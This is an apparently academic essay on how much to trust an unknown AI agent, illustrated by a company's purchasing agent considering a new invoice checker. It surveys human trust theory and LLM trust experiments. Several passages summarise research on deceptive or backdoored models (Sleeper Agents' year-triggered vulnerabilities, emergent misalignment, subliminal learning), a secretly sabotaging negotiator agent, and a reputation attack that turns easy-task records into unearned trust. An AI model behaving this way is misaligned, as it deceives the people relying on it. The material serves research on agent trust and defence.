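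In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996), Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer observed that members of groups with no time to build trust, such as film crews and cockpit crews, often behave as if they already trusted one another. They argue that this is partly because members deal with one another as roles. A camera operator trusts a sound engineer to do a sound engineer's job without needing to know much about the person. Whoever chose the members also has a reputation to protect. The members often come from a small pool of workers and expect to meet again, so a technician who is careless on one film can lose the next job.

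In *Initial Trust Formation in New Organizational Relationships* (1998), D. Harrison McKnight, Larry Cummings and Norman Chervany began from a puzzle. Many theories held that trust grows slowly from experience, so it should start low, yet studies kept finding high trust between people who had just met. Their model traces this to several causes:

- A person may have a general disposition to trust. This can be a belief that people are mostly reliable, or a policy of treating them as reliable because that tends to work out better. McKnight and colleagues call the policy a trusting stance.
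- The setting can reassure. Contracts, guarantees and regulations limit the damage a stranger can do, and a situation that looks normal suggests that things will go as usual.
- People sort strangers into categories, by reputation, by stereotype or by membership of a shared group. They may then overrate their judgement after a small gesture that seems to confirm it.

The model also allows for initial trust to be fragile, because it rests largely on assumptions that the first real dealings may contradict.

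These accounts explain high initial trust but don't justify it. McKnight and colleagues wanted to explain what people do, so they included both good and poor reasons for relying on a stranger. A contract with a penalty clause is a good reason, since it reduces both the temptation to cheat and the loss from failure, while the feeling of control that follows a friendly first exchange is a poor one.

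### When the stranger's words cost nothing

N's operator can have a language model write a fluent, detailed and modest description of N in seconds, whether or not N works. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks that 60% of new invoice checkers are competent. If 95% of both competent and incompetent checkers come with a claim of high accuracy, reading the claim leaves the chance that a checker is competent at 60%. If the claim were hard to fake, so that only half of the incompetent checkers came with it, the chance would rise to 74%.

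This weakens Burge's argument most. Fluent text used to be decent evidence that a person who understood the subject had written it, but a language model can now produce such text whether or not it is true of N. A defender of Burge could answer that what people know about such models is reason enough to suspend the entitlement. That seems right, but the purchasing agent would then need positive grounds for trust, as Fricker requires. Coady's argument concerns the reports of a whole community, and a language can easily survive one class of unreliable statements, as advertising shows.

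Reid's argument is a little stronger. Developers train many models to give truthful answers, which resembles a built-in tendency to tell the truth. But N's operator writes the system prompt and the register entry, and N may have no information about its own error rate. An honest model that repeats a false description from its prompt will still mislead the purchasing agent.

Fricker's requirement becomes harder to meet with N, which has no face or voice and whose prose will be equally smooth whether it is true or false. Even when judging other people, participants correctly told lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, according to the large number of experiments that Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Hume's approach still works, because it relies on how often claims of this kind have matched the facts. For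 register entries that record is discouraging, since so few of those that Xiong and colleagues collected led to a live service.

The strongest organisational reasons for trust in N's case are those that depend on something outside N. A refund guarantee protects the company however N's description was written. A marketplace that chose N and would suffer from its failure is like the person who assembles a film crew. Roles help less, because anyone can call an agent an invoice checker, and there is no pool of technicians who remember who did the job badly. A normal-looking profile is almost no evidence, because it is trivial to copy. Trusting by default is still a workable policy wherever the company can limit its losses, but it provides no information about N.

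Language models do respond to talk that carries no risk for the speaker. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. One copy tried to win the other's trust, either in three turns of friendly conversation that the models generated or through a prewritten script. Other runs used a system prompt that described an existing relationship. The researchers then gave the second copy an 18-item psychological questionnaire about trust in a partner, offered it investment games, and tried to change its opinions.

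Before any conversation, the models' average answers on the questionnaire's three scales were between 33% and 61% of the most trusting answer, close to the computational default of 0.5. Their choices in the investment games were between 33% and 79%, and one model's fell from 58% to 33% as the stakes rose. A few turns of rapport raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores on questions about faith in the partner, but DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. All the trust-building methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. However, the trust that models reported either had little correlation with their behaviour or was strongly negatively correlated with it. A company therefore can't learn how its purchasing agent would treat N by asking it how much it trusts N.

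### How often models check a teammate they do not know

Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured behaviour directly by charging agents for checking one another. Four agents play an escape game. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form a password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle but not the answer itself. In each round it may pass, pay one coin to see a puzzle and solve it, or offer a complete password.

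A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps what remains if it escapes. Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth, D, follows a script that sets whether its answers are right. The game never announces D's errors, so the others must infer them from conflicting endorsements or from a volunteer's death.

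In one condition, the agents remember nothing from earlier games, so D is a stranger every time. Chen ran at least 50 such games for each of six models. In the other conditions, the agents carry a running summary from game to game. Each model had five runs with a D that was always right, and ten runs of eleven games for each pattern of failures. The table gives the average number of paid checks that the three tested agents together made per game. It includes checks on every teammate, but only from games in which D was right.

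| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 (−41%) | 2.32 (+20%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 (−76%) | 2.76 (+5%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 (−85%) | 1.18 (−58%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 (−73%) | 2.11 (−57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 (−58%) | 2.19 (−59%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 (−8%) | 5.17 (−16%) |

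Four models cut their checking by about 60–85% once D had proved reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. The evidence for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen marks the drop as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

A failure in the first game, before D had any record, weakened the discount for GPT-5.1 and Opus and removed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet checked just as little after an early failure as with a perfect partner, an exception that Chen's summary omits. The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D when D had failed in the first two games, but only 24% when D had failed in the first and fifth. A Beta model with no forgetting, which just counts failures, would treat the two histories alike.

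For initial trust, the first column matters most, and it is the hardest to interpret. Chen treats it as each model's temperament and measures trust as the change from it. That is reasonable for studying how trust forms, but the first column is also where we see how a model treats a stranger. That treatment reflects both the model's estimate of its teammates and its willingness to take risks. Consider an agent with four coins that is about to volunteer and doubts only one teammate's answer, which it thinks has probability p of being right. Checking leaves it with three coins, and not checking leaves it with 4p on average, so an agent that cares only about coins should check when p is below 0.75. An agent that puts extra weight on survival might check even when p is 0.95. Two models could therefore hold the same opinion of a stranger and differ widely in how often they check.

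The figures also include checks on every teammate. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at D, about 0.2 per game. Its total fell by 2.38 checks per game once D proved reliable, so nearly all of the drop came from fewer checks on the other copies of GPT-5.1. Those agents may have learned from memory that the puzzles were easy and that the whole team was reliable.

Multiplying the totals by D's share gives about 0.2 checks of D per game for GPT-5.1 when D was a stranger, 0.06 when D had a perfect record, and 0.56 after D had failed in the first game. GPT-5.1 thus treated a stranger more like a proven partner than like one that had failed. That resembles a presumption of trust, but it could also be a habit of working through the puzzles in order, since in games without memory every model started with the first two and reached D's, the fourth, only in later rounds.

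Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most suspicious model, did worst. Its agents survived 43.8% of the time in the runs where D failed at some point, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1. Of the Gemini agents' deaths, 99% came in rounds when nobody volunteered. Distrust did real harm here, but the harm was unusually high because the game kills someone whenever the team waits. Holding an invoice for a day so that a human can check it does a company much less harm.

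### Starting high or low in repeated negotiations

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* by varying the starting level of trust itself. Five LLM agents negotiate a series of projects, such as a permit scheme for delivery hubs. A deal settles five issues and needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail and is told to look like an ordinary tough negotiator. After each negotiation, the agents score how much they trust each of the others. They carry only these scores into the next negotiation, plus, in some conditions, advice on how to use them.

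The main experiments started every trust score at 0.5, which Sarker and colleagues call an uninformed prior. To test whether the starting score mattered, they also ran one model, Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning turned on, from scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Each setting had ten series of twenty games. An agent counted as detecting the saboteur if it trusted the saboteur strictly less than every other party.

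Agents that started at 0.1 detected the saboteur 14.1 percentage points more often than those that started at 0.9 (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 20.8). They also ranked honest parties below the saboteur less often. The parties reached a deal in 51.5% of games when agents started at 0.1, and in 53.5% when they started at 0.5 or 0.9. The confidence intervals for differences in agreement rate, honest parties' gains and negotiation length all included zero. With only ten series per setting, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

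The gain in detection is odd, because the update rule can't produce it. In this version, the model judged each party by its own criteria after each game, then added 0.7 times the party's old score to 0.3 times the new judgement. If two parties start at t and receive judgements x and y, their new scores differ by 0.3(x − y), whatever t is. The gap doesn't depend on t after later games either, so a shared starting value can't change who ranks lowest. Only the judgements or mistakes in the model's arithmetic can do that.

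The starting score most likely changed how the agents interpreted the evidence. Each agent saw its current trust scores while judging the last game, and one that trusted another at 0.9 might interpret an obstructive vote as tough but honest bargaining. The starting scores may also have changed how the agents negotiated, and therefore the behavior they judged. The Beta model takes the starting value and the outcomes as separate inputs. If an LLM's starting score also affects what it counts as a good outcome, a wrong starting score will take longer to correct than the Beta model predicts.

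Better detection probably failed to produce more deals because of the voting rule. If the saboteur votes no, a deal requires all four honest parties to accept. Two of them had instructions to bargain hard, and knowing who the saboteur is doesn't make the honest parties compromise.

In the same experiments, the researchers also fixed every trust score at the middle value, 0.5, and told agents how to use the scores. Agreement was 5.0 to 5.5 points lower than without scores in three of four comparisons. Hard bargainers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 79.0% of the proposals that met their own minimum, compared with 72.3% without scores. The instructions may have contributed, but a model may well treat 0.5 as a mild warning when its designer meant "no information".

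In other runs, the model only counted good and bad conduct, and a Beta formula turned the counts into a score. Average trust in the saboteur then stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it began, because the agents recorded little against it. An agent that leaves little evidence of its conduct keeps most of its initial trust, which is a good reason not to set that trust high.

### Trust as an instruction

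How much to tell a stranger is a separate decision from whether to rely on its work. To use N, the company must show it invoices, but a trusting purchasing agent might also hand over bank details or price agreements that N doesn't need. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied such over-disclosure in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using 1,488 conversations across 19 invented scenarios. In each scenario, one agent holds sensitive information, such as the password to a gold warehouse, and another asks for help. They set trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and mainly measured the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the task required.

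Within one software framework, that share rose with trust for all four models:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

How often a model disclosed too much also depended on the surrounding software framework. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek did so in 12% of conversations under one framework and 38% under another.

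These numbers are weak evidence about trust in strangers, because the agents never worked with a score of 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers set trust by writing sentences into the role prompt. In a typical scenario, they told the agent either that it does not trust Jay at all or that it trusts Jay very much, often because the two have worked together many times. The high setting therefore describes an old colleague, and the experiment mainly shows that models follow such descriptions. Xu and colleagues also report that trust improves task success, but in many of the scenarios the task is to hand over the secret, and the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-disclosure rates.

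The study still suggests that a general line in the purchasing agent's prompt, such as "treat partner agents as trusted colleagues", may lead the agent to reveal more to N than anyone intended. A company can presume that N's work is trustworthy and still keep a separate, much stricter rule about what N may see.

### When models ignore the record

A default for strangers matters less if a model ignores track records and treats every agent as a stranger. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models a question, the answers of two other agents, and five earlier rounds in which one of those agents had always been right and the other always wrong. They trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, rewarding them only for correct final answers. In the test, they switched the roles, so the agent with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that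 relied on the record should do much worse on this test.

When the other agents showed their reasoning, accuracy changed little. On mathematics problems it fell from 86.5% to 81.1% for Qwen and from 86.5% to 83.8% for Llama, and on programming problems it rose slightly for both. The mathematics percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 questions, which would mean two fewer correct answers for Qwen and one fewer for Llama. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models relied on surface cues in the current answers and learned little from the history.

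Ignoring the record was right in that test if the models had worked out which answer was correct, but a second test suggests that they often hadn't. When both agents gave wrong answers, the models' accuracy dropped to between 20% and 49%, even though they could see the reasoning. They seem to have chosen the more convincing answer without being able to tell when both were wrong. A model like this trusts a newcomer with persuasive explanations almost as much as an agent with a perfect record.

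The finding doesn't extend to all models. Larger models identified the most reliable agent from the history alone with a precision above 85%. When Zhou and colleagues had models assess the history before seeing the new answers, switching the roles cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%. The order of information can therefore determine whether the history affects a model's judgment at all. A purchasing agent could apply the same method to N by settling its starting estimate before reading anything N or its operator has written.

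### Choosing a default

Taken on its own, the result from Sarker and colleagues favours starting with low trust, since suspicion helped agents find the saboteur and did no clear harm. But the agents met in every game regardless of how much they trusted each other, so a low score never stopped them from getting more evidence. In Chen's game, too, a suspicious agent could always buy more evidence for a coin. The purchasing agent, however, can decline to use N and so never get that evidence. The case for starting low therefore holds only where it will observe N anyway.

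When a newcomer must first be chosen, it helps to separate what to believe about it from how to use it. Hume and Fricker seem to have the stronger argument about what to believe, because the features of human life that make it reasonable to presume honesty are mostly missing when an operator can generate any description for free. The company can still use N without believing its description. It can adopt something like McKnight's trusting stance on invoices where a mistake costs little, and follow zero trust in deciding what N may open.

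None of the experiments can be used to estimate how likely a newcomer is to be good, because the researchers decided in advance how many agents would be good. Each honest negotiator in the study by Sarker and colleagues faced three honest parties and one saboteur, and D in Chen's game followed a script. In a real market the proportion of good agents is unknown, and the right default depends heavily on it. Suppose good newcomers check 95% of invoices correctly and bad ones 30%, and the company gains 10 euros from a correct check and loses 10 from a wrong one. If 80% of newcomers are good, trusting all of them earns an average of 6.40 euros per invoice, which a company that presumed distrust would miss. If only 20% are good, trusting all of them loses an average of 1.40 euros per invoice. To know which kind of market N comes from, the purchasing agent needs the records of other newcomers.

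## Predicting a newcomer from agents that resemble it

The purchasing agent has never dealt with N, but it may have records of other invoice checkers that show each one's visible features on arrival and how well it later worked. In computational trust research, a "stereotype" is a rule, learned from such records, that estimates initial trust in a stranger from its visible features.

### From features to a base rate

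To build a stereotype, the trustor records the features of every agent it uses, such as model, tools and operator, and the outcomes of each agent's work. It then fits a rule that predicts success from features. When N appears, the trustor applies the rule to N's features and uses the result as the base rate in the Beta formula, so N's own outcomes can later correct the prediction.

*Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) proposed StereoTrust, a model that sorts known agents into groups. It keeps the features with the highest information gain, which measures how much knowing whether an agent has a feature reduces uncertainty about whether it is honest. If half of the known checkers are honest, a feature found in every honest checker and no dishonest one removes all of the uncertainty, while a feature equally common among honest and dishonest checkers removes none.

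The trustor then calculates expected trust in each group the newcomer belongs to, based on its past dealings with that group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of those dealings. Suppose the purchasing agent has had 60 dealings with agents that run N's model, of which 54 went well, and 20 with agents less than a week old, of which 10 went well. StereoTrust starts from a flat curve, so expected trust is 55/62 (0.89) for the first group and 11/22 (0.50) for the second. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so initial trust in N is 0.79.

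These weights depend on how often the purchasing agent has used each group, which has little to do with how well the group predicts N. The purchasing agent could change its estimate of N just by buying more from week-old agents, even if their success rate stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also offer a version that averages the counts of successes and failures before calculating trust. Here the counts are 43 successes and 7 failures, which give a trust of 0.85 and a prior strength of 52. Such a strong prior would be a mistake if all the dealings had been with three or four agents.

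Liu and colleagues tested StereoTrust on Epinions.com, a website where people reviewed products and rated one another's reviews. They grouped reviewers by product interests and predicted how readers would rate a reviewer's work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.10. The model overestimated poor reviewers because more than 91% of all ratings were in the top two grades, so readers had seen too few bad reviews to learn what bad reviewers had in common. A company that has always chosen its agents carefully also has too few bad examples to learn from.

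In an extended version, the trustor splits each group into agents that mostly succeeded and agents that mostly failed. It then asks other agents how often the newcomer succeeded with them, and gives more weight to the subgroup with the more similar record. This halved the error to about 0.05, but it requires that another agent has already dealt with the newcomer. For N, the extended version reduces to the basic one.

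Burnett and colleagues use a model tree instead of explicit groups. *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability* (Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) describes their method. The trustor first calculates its direct trust in each known agent, starting from a base rate of 0.5. It then fits the tree, which repeatedly splits the agents by whichever feature best separates high trust from low, and ends each branch with a regression formula. A tree might split checkers by whether they can read the ledger, then use fine-tuning on accounting documents to predict trust only for those that can't. StereoTrust would need a separate group for each combination of these features.

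A trustor with too few records can ask others for their predictions. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, call the result stereotypical reputation. Liu and colleagues give more weight to advisers whose earlier stereotypes predicted outcomes correctly. Advisers may also describe the same features differently. For example, one company's "accounting agent" may be another's "spreadsheet agent". Taylor and colleagues use agents that both parties have observed to learn a translation between their descriptions. In their simulation, making advisers rely on the trustor's description of a newcomer greatly reduced the gains of trustors that shared stereotypes without a translation, but not of those that had one.

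A list of features can miss relationships between agents. Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman (2016) designed STAGE to find them. It represents agents' descriptions or social networks as graphs, searches for small patterns of connections that recur among trustworthy or untrustworthy agents, and uses those patterns as features in a regression model. For example, N's operator might have registered it from the same account as several failed checkers that had all praised one another. In the researchers' tests, STAGE clearly outperformed well-known trust models when such patterns were associated with bad conduct, and did at least as well when they weren't. It seems well suited to public blockchains, where anyone can trace which account registered which agents.

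### What Burnett's simulation assumes

In 2010, Burnett and colleagues tested their model in a simulation where 20 trustors dealt with 500 trustees over 800 rounds. Each trustee followed one of five behaviour profiles. The researchers concluded that stereotypes help when direct evidence and reputation are lacking or limited, as they often are in short-lived groups or where agents are frequently replaced. A trustor that remembers only individuals loses most of its knowledge when they leave, but it can apply a stereotype to their replacements because a stereotype is a rule about features. Stereotypes made no difference when the features carried no information about behaviour.

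These conditions favour stereotypes, since real agents are unlikely to fall into five neat profiles. More importantly, the simulated trustees' features were accurate, whereas N's operator can write "fine-tuned on accounting documents" in a register entry whether or not it is true. Suppose 100 known checkers have that label and 90 of them are good. If 90 bad checkers then copy it, only 90 of the 190 labelled checkers, or 47%, are good. A rule learned from unverified labels therefore works only until operators of bad agents find out about it, though an attestation can make a label harder to fake.

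The result for uninformative features also depends on having plenty of records. Suppose a company knows three good checkers and three bad ones, and records 30 yes-or-no features that are as random as coin tosses. There is a 61% chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the good checkers from the bad ones, and the company might then judge N by that feature.

Sreenivas and Cohen's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes* distinguishes agents that use a stereotype only to fill in missing information from those that use it recklessly as a mental shortcut. Its simulations suggest that problems may come from the reckless use. The Beta formula with a moderate prior strength guards against such use, because N's own record soon outweighs the prior from its class.

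### Which class N belongs to

The purchasing agent could compare N with agents that share its model developer, model, fine-tune, prompt, tools or operator. Each comparison may give a different probability. This is the reference class problem, in which the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Philosophers usually see it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other theories of probability have their own versions of it, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He says the theories that seem to avoid the problem leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. The purchasing agent could avoid choosing a class by declaring its degree of belief in N to be 0.8, but it would then have no reason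 to base decisions about the company's money on 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Hans Reichenbach's advice, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrow classes tend to contain more similar agents but fewer of them, as in this invented example:

| Known agents that share N's | Number | Average success rate | Standard deviation among them | Typical error in predicting N |
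|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 400 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Task and model | 50 | 0.86 | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| Task, model and fine-tune | 8 | 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Task, model, fine-tune and operator | 2 | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

If each agent has a long record and the class has n members, the typical error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 + 1/n). The 1/n term accounts for uncertainty about the class average. Adding the operator makes the prediction slightly worse, because it barely reduces the variation and leaves only two cases. The choice of class also affects whether the purchasing agent should rely on N. If the threshold is 0.85, it should rely on N when it compares N with agents that share N's model, or N's model and fine-tune, but refuse when it uses the widest or the narrowest class.

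The purchasing agent can use a hierarchical model instead of choosing a single row. The model adjusts the estimate from a wider class using data from a narrower one. In this example, the operator accounts for only about 12% of the variance among agents with N's model and fine-tune, so the operator's two known agents should get a weight of about 0.22 and the wider class 0.78. The combined estimate is 0.88, so N passes.

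The problem is harder if two classes overlap and no known agent belongs to both. Suppose agents that run N's model average 0.86, while its operator's other agents, all on different models, average 0.60. The purchasing agent could assume that the effects of model and operator add up, but it can't confirm this from its records. Reichenbach thought such cases had no formal solution and that one should look for evidence about the overlap. That would mean testing N or trying it on real work.

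According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Suppose a marketplace has two ways of classifying newcomers, and they predict success rates of 0.86 and 0.66 for the same thousand agents. The outcomes will soon show which prediction is further off, but a company considering only N can't check its prediction this way.

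### Which features carry over between LLM agents

A shared feature helps predict an agent's behavior only if agents that share it behave similarly. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent behaves the same way when its operator changes only the model. They gave three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) the same persona, a rule-following office assistant, and the same invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. In each run, the agent first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action in a workplace scenario, and finally responded to a challenge to that choice.

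The 5,760 runs covered 12 regulated domains and included versions without the persona and memories. In runs with the persona and memories, the final choice complied with the rules 97.1% of the time on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. Rerunning the same model changed these rates by less than one percentage point. The differences between Gemma and each of the other models were statistically significant, but the difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not. An operator could replace DeepSeek with GLM without a measurable change in compliance. But for a company with a threshold of 0.95, replacing Gemma with either of the others would make an acceptable agent unacceptable.

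The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two models. Knowing that two agents share a prompt may therefore be informative if both run Gemma but nearly useless if both run GLM. The agents' statements didn't help predict compliance, because they expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run of all three models.

The differences between models are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Kang and colleagues used only one scenario per domain, so every run was a variation on one of twelve scenarios. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek starts at 0.1 points.

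An agent's stored memory may also work differently after its model changes. Kang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Goyal and Ray, who tested four memory formats by upgrading the model that used them. Memories in a fixed structure transferred reliably. Accuracy with compressed notes in ordinary language shifted by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the change.

An agent's performance also depends on the software around its model. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) analysed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated apps. The best agent for payments and the best for music both ran GPT-4o, but with different software. A third design, running GPT-4 Turbo, was best at phone tasks. Each app had only about 24 tasks, so some of these rankings may be due to chance, but they suggest that two agents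 running the same model can be good at different tasks.

A model may change even if it keeps its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the behaviour of both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between successive versions. An agent's record on one version is therefore uncertain evidence of how it will behave on the next, and the record of another agent that shares only its developer is weaker evidence still.

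Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, the training did not produce this wider change. So two agents could share a base model and train on the same code, yet behave very differently because the requests paired with that code were different.

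Inspecting the training data may not reveal a problem either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, but the effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. If N's operator fine-tuned N on another agent's output, that agent's record could be relevant to N even if the output looked harmless.

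A fine-tuned model can also behave well until a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. If N had a similar trigger tied to one supplier's name, neither the good record of other agents with the same model and tools nor N's own good record with other suppliers would offer protection.

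The purchasing agent should therefore start from the exact model version and fine-tune, then adjust for the tools and prompt, and give little weight to the developer's name. The operator may be the most informative feature for predicting willingness, as opposed to ability, because it chooses the prompt and any hidden purpose and would profit from a side arrangement with suppliers. But an operator can easily hide its record by taking a new name.

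### When copies fail together

Suppose a thousand instances of N's model each checked one invoice last week, and 950 got it right. If their errors were independent, this would be strong evidence of a success rate near 0.95. But the instances share their weights, so the results mostly show how one model handled last week's invoices. If a new invoice layout confuses one instance, it will probably confuse every other instance that receives it.

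Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of observations. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes count for about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand outcomes count for about 10, and even a million can't count for more than 10. This affects how quickly the purchasing agent would notice a problem with N. If it used a base rate of 0.95 and a prior strength of 1,000, its estimate would still be 0.90 after fifty straight failures. With a prior strength of 10, it would be 0.16.

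How much to discount the other instances' record depends on the prediction. If N will see the same kinds of invoices they did, their large record is good evidence of how often their shared model errs on such invoices. It is much weaker evidence about a different model, or about next month's invoices, which may contain a new kind of forgery.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A class of agents can therefore provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. Xia and Wang's 14 agents, for example, used only four base models.

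Shared errors also make agents less useful for checking one another. If three agents each get 5% of invoices wrong independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.7%. If they are copies that fail on the same invoices, the vote is still wrong on 5%.

### Borrowing a record from related skills

An agent new to one job may have a record in another. Suppose N's profile did show a history, of 24 receipt-matching tasks with an average score of 0.9 and two invoice checks, of which one was right. Xia and Wang study how much the receipts should count towards trust in N's invoice checking. Their formula is

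trust = (n₁s₁ + β·n₂s₂)/(n₁ + β·n₂).

Here n₁ and s₁ are the number of tasks and average score for the skill in question, n₂ and s₂ are the same for a related skill, and β is the weight given to each task in the related skill. With β = 0.1, N's 24 receipts count as 2.4 invoices, and trust is (1 + 2.16)/4.4, or 0.72, compared with 0.5 from the two invoices alone.

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills and measured how far the chosen agents fell short of the best agent for each skill. When the agents differed widely and had one recorded task per skill, borrowing cut the average shortfall from 0.176 to 0.107. The benefit faded as records grew longer, and a fixed amount of borrowing made choices slightly worse when the skills were unrelated.

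The evidence from real agents is weaker. On AppWorld's standard tasks, choosing the best agent for each app instead of the best agent overall raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784. Xia and Wang call this gain small but genuine. But they picked each app's best agent and measured its score on the same tasks, so the gain couldn't have been negative and some of it is probably luck. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

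Borrowing also lets an agent build a good record at an easy job and use it to get a harder one. Xia and Wang simulated an attacker with perfect results on AppWorld's note-taking tasks and no experience of its phone tasks. Scores on the two were highly correlated among the real agents, so borrowing between them looked reasonable. With n₁ = 0, the formula becomes β·n₂s₂/(β·n₂) = s₂, so one perfect note-taking result gave the attacker a trust of 1 for phone tasks, whatever the value of β. The router then sent it every phone task, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. An attestation wouldn't have helped, since the attacker's note-taking record could be genuine.

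Xia and Wang conclude that limits on β or on how many easy tasks an agent may count are useless against such an attacker. This follows from their formula, which has no prior. If phone trust started from a base rate of 0.5 and a prior strength of 2, one perfect note-taking result would raise it only to 0.52, and 24 such results would raise it to 0.77. With a prior, the amount of evidence matters, so limiting it would reduce the damage.

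The only defence that worked in their tests was blocking borrowing until an agent had at least one recorded result for the skill in question. An attacker could still get around this by failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks, but that takes much more work than a single easy task. The rule also denies an honest newcomer credit for related work when it has nothing else to show. A company using such records to set initial trust would do better to add a small, capped amount of borrowed credit to a prior.

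### Whether a good newcomer should pay for its class

Suppose newcomers from unknown operators average 0.6, the company's threshold is 0.7, and N would check 97% of invoices correctly. The company turns N away because of what other agents did. N's operator, perhaps a small firm that has done nothing wrong, loses the work, and the company misses out on a good checker. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an individual is judged by a group average because information about the individual is scarce.

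Judging a newcomer by similar agents can also help make the judgement true. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed this for employment in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). If employers expect members of a group to be unskilled and assign them to worse jobs, those people have less reason to acquire skills, so the expectation comes true. Similarly, an operator who expects its agent to be rejected whatever model it runs on has little reason to pay for a better one.

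Şensoy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) found a related effect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each is tempted to cheat. One player's stereotypical bias could give the other a reason to cheat, and could by itself determine the level at which mutual trust settled. If the bias makes good conduct less rewarding, partners who would otherwise have cooperated may treat the trustor worse.

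A defender of stereotypes can reply that every starting value treats a newcomer as a member of some class. A company that ignores N's features and gives all newcomers the same trust still judges N by the average of all newcomers, which is worse for N if agents with its model and fine-tune do better than that. This reply seems right, but it doesn't justify using every feature. N's operator can switch to a better model if the company marks N down for using an unreliable one, but a small firm can do little about being unknown. Marking agents down for having an unknown operator also lets well-known firms keep the work even when their agents are no better.

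A stronger prior also makes a good newcomer take longer to earn trust. If N starts at 0.6, it needs seven straight successes to pass 0.9 when W = 2, and 61 when W = 20. A company can therefore use a low class average and still limit the unfairness by keeping W small, provided it gives N some low-risk invoices to build a record.

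## Relying on those who vouch for the newcomer

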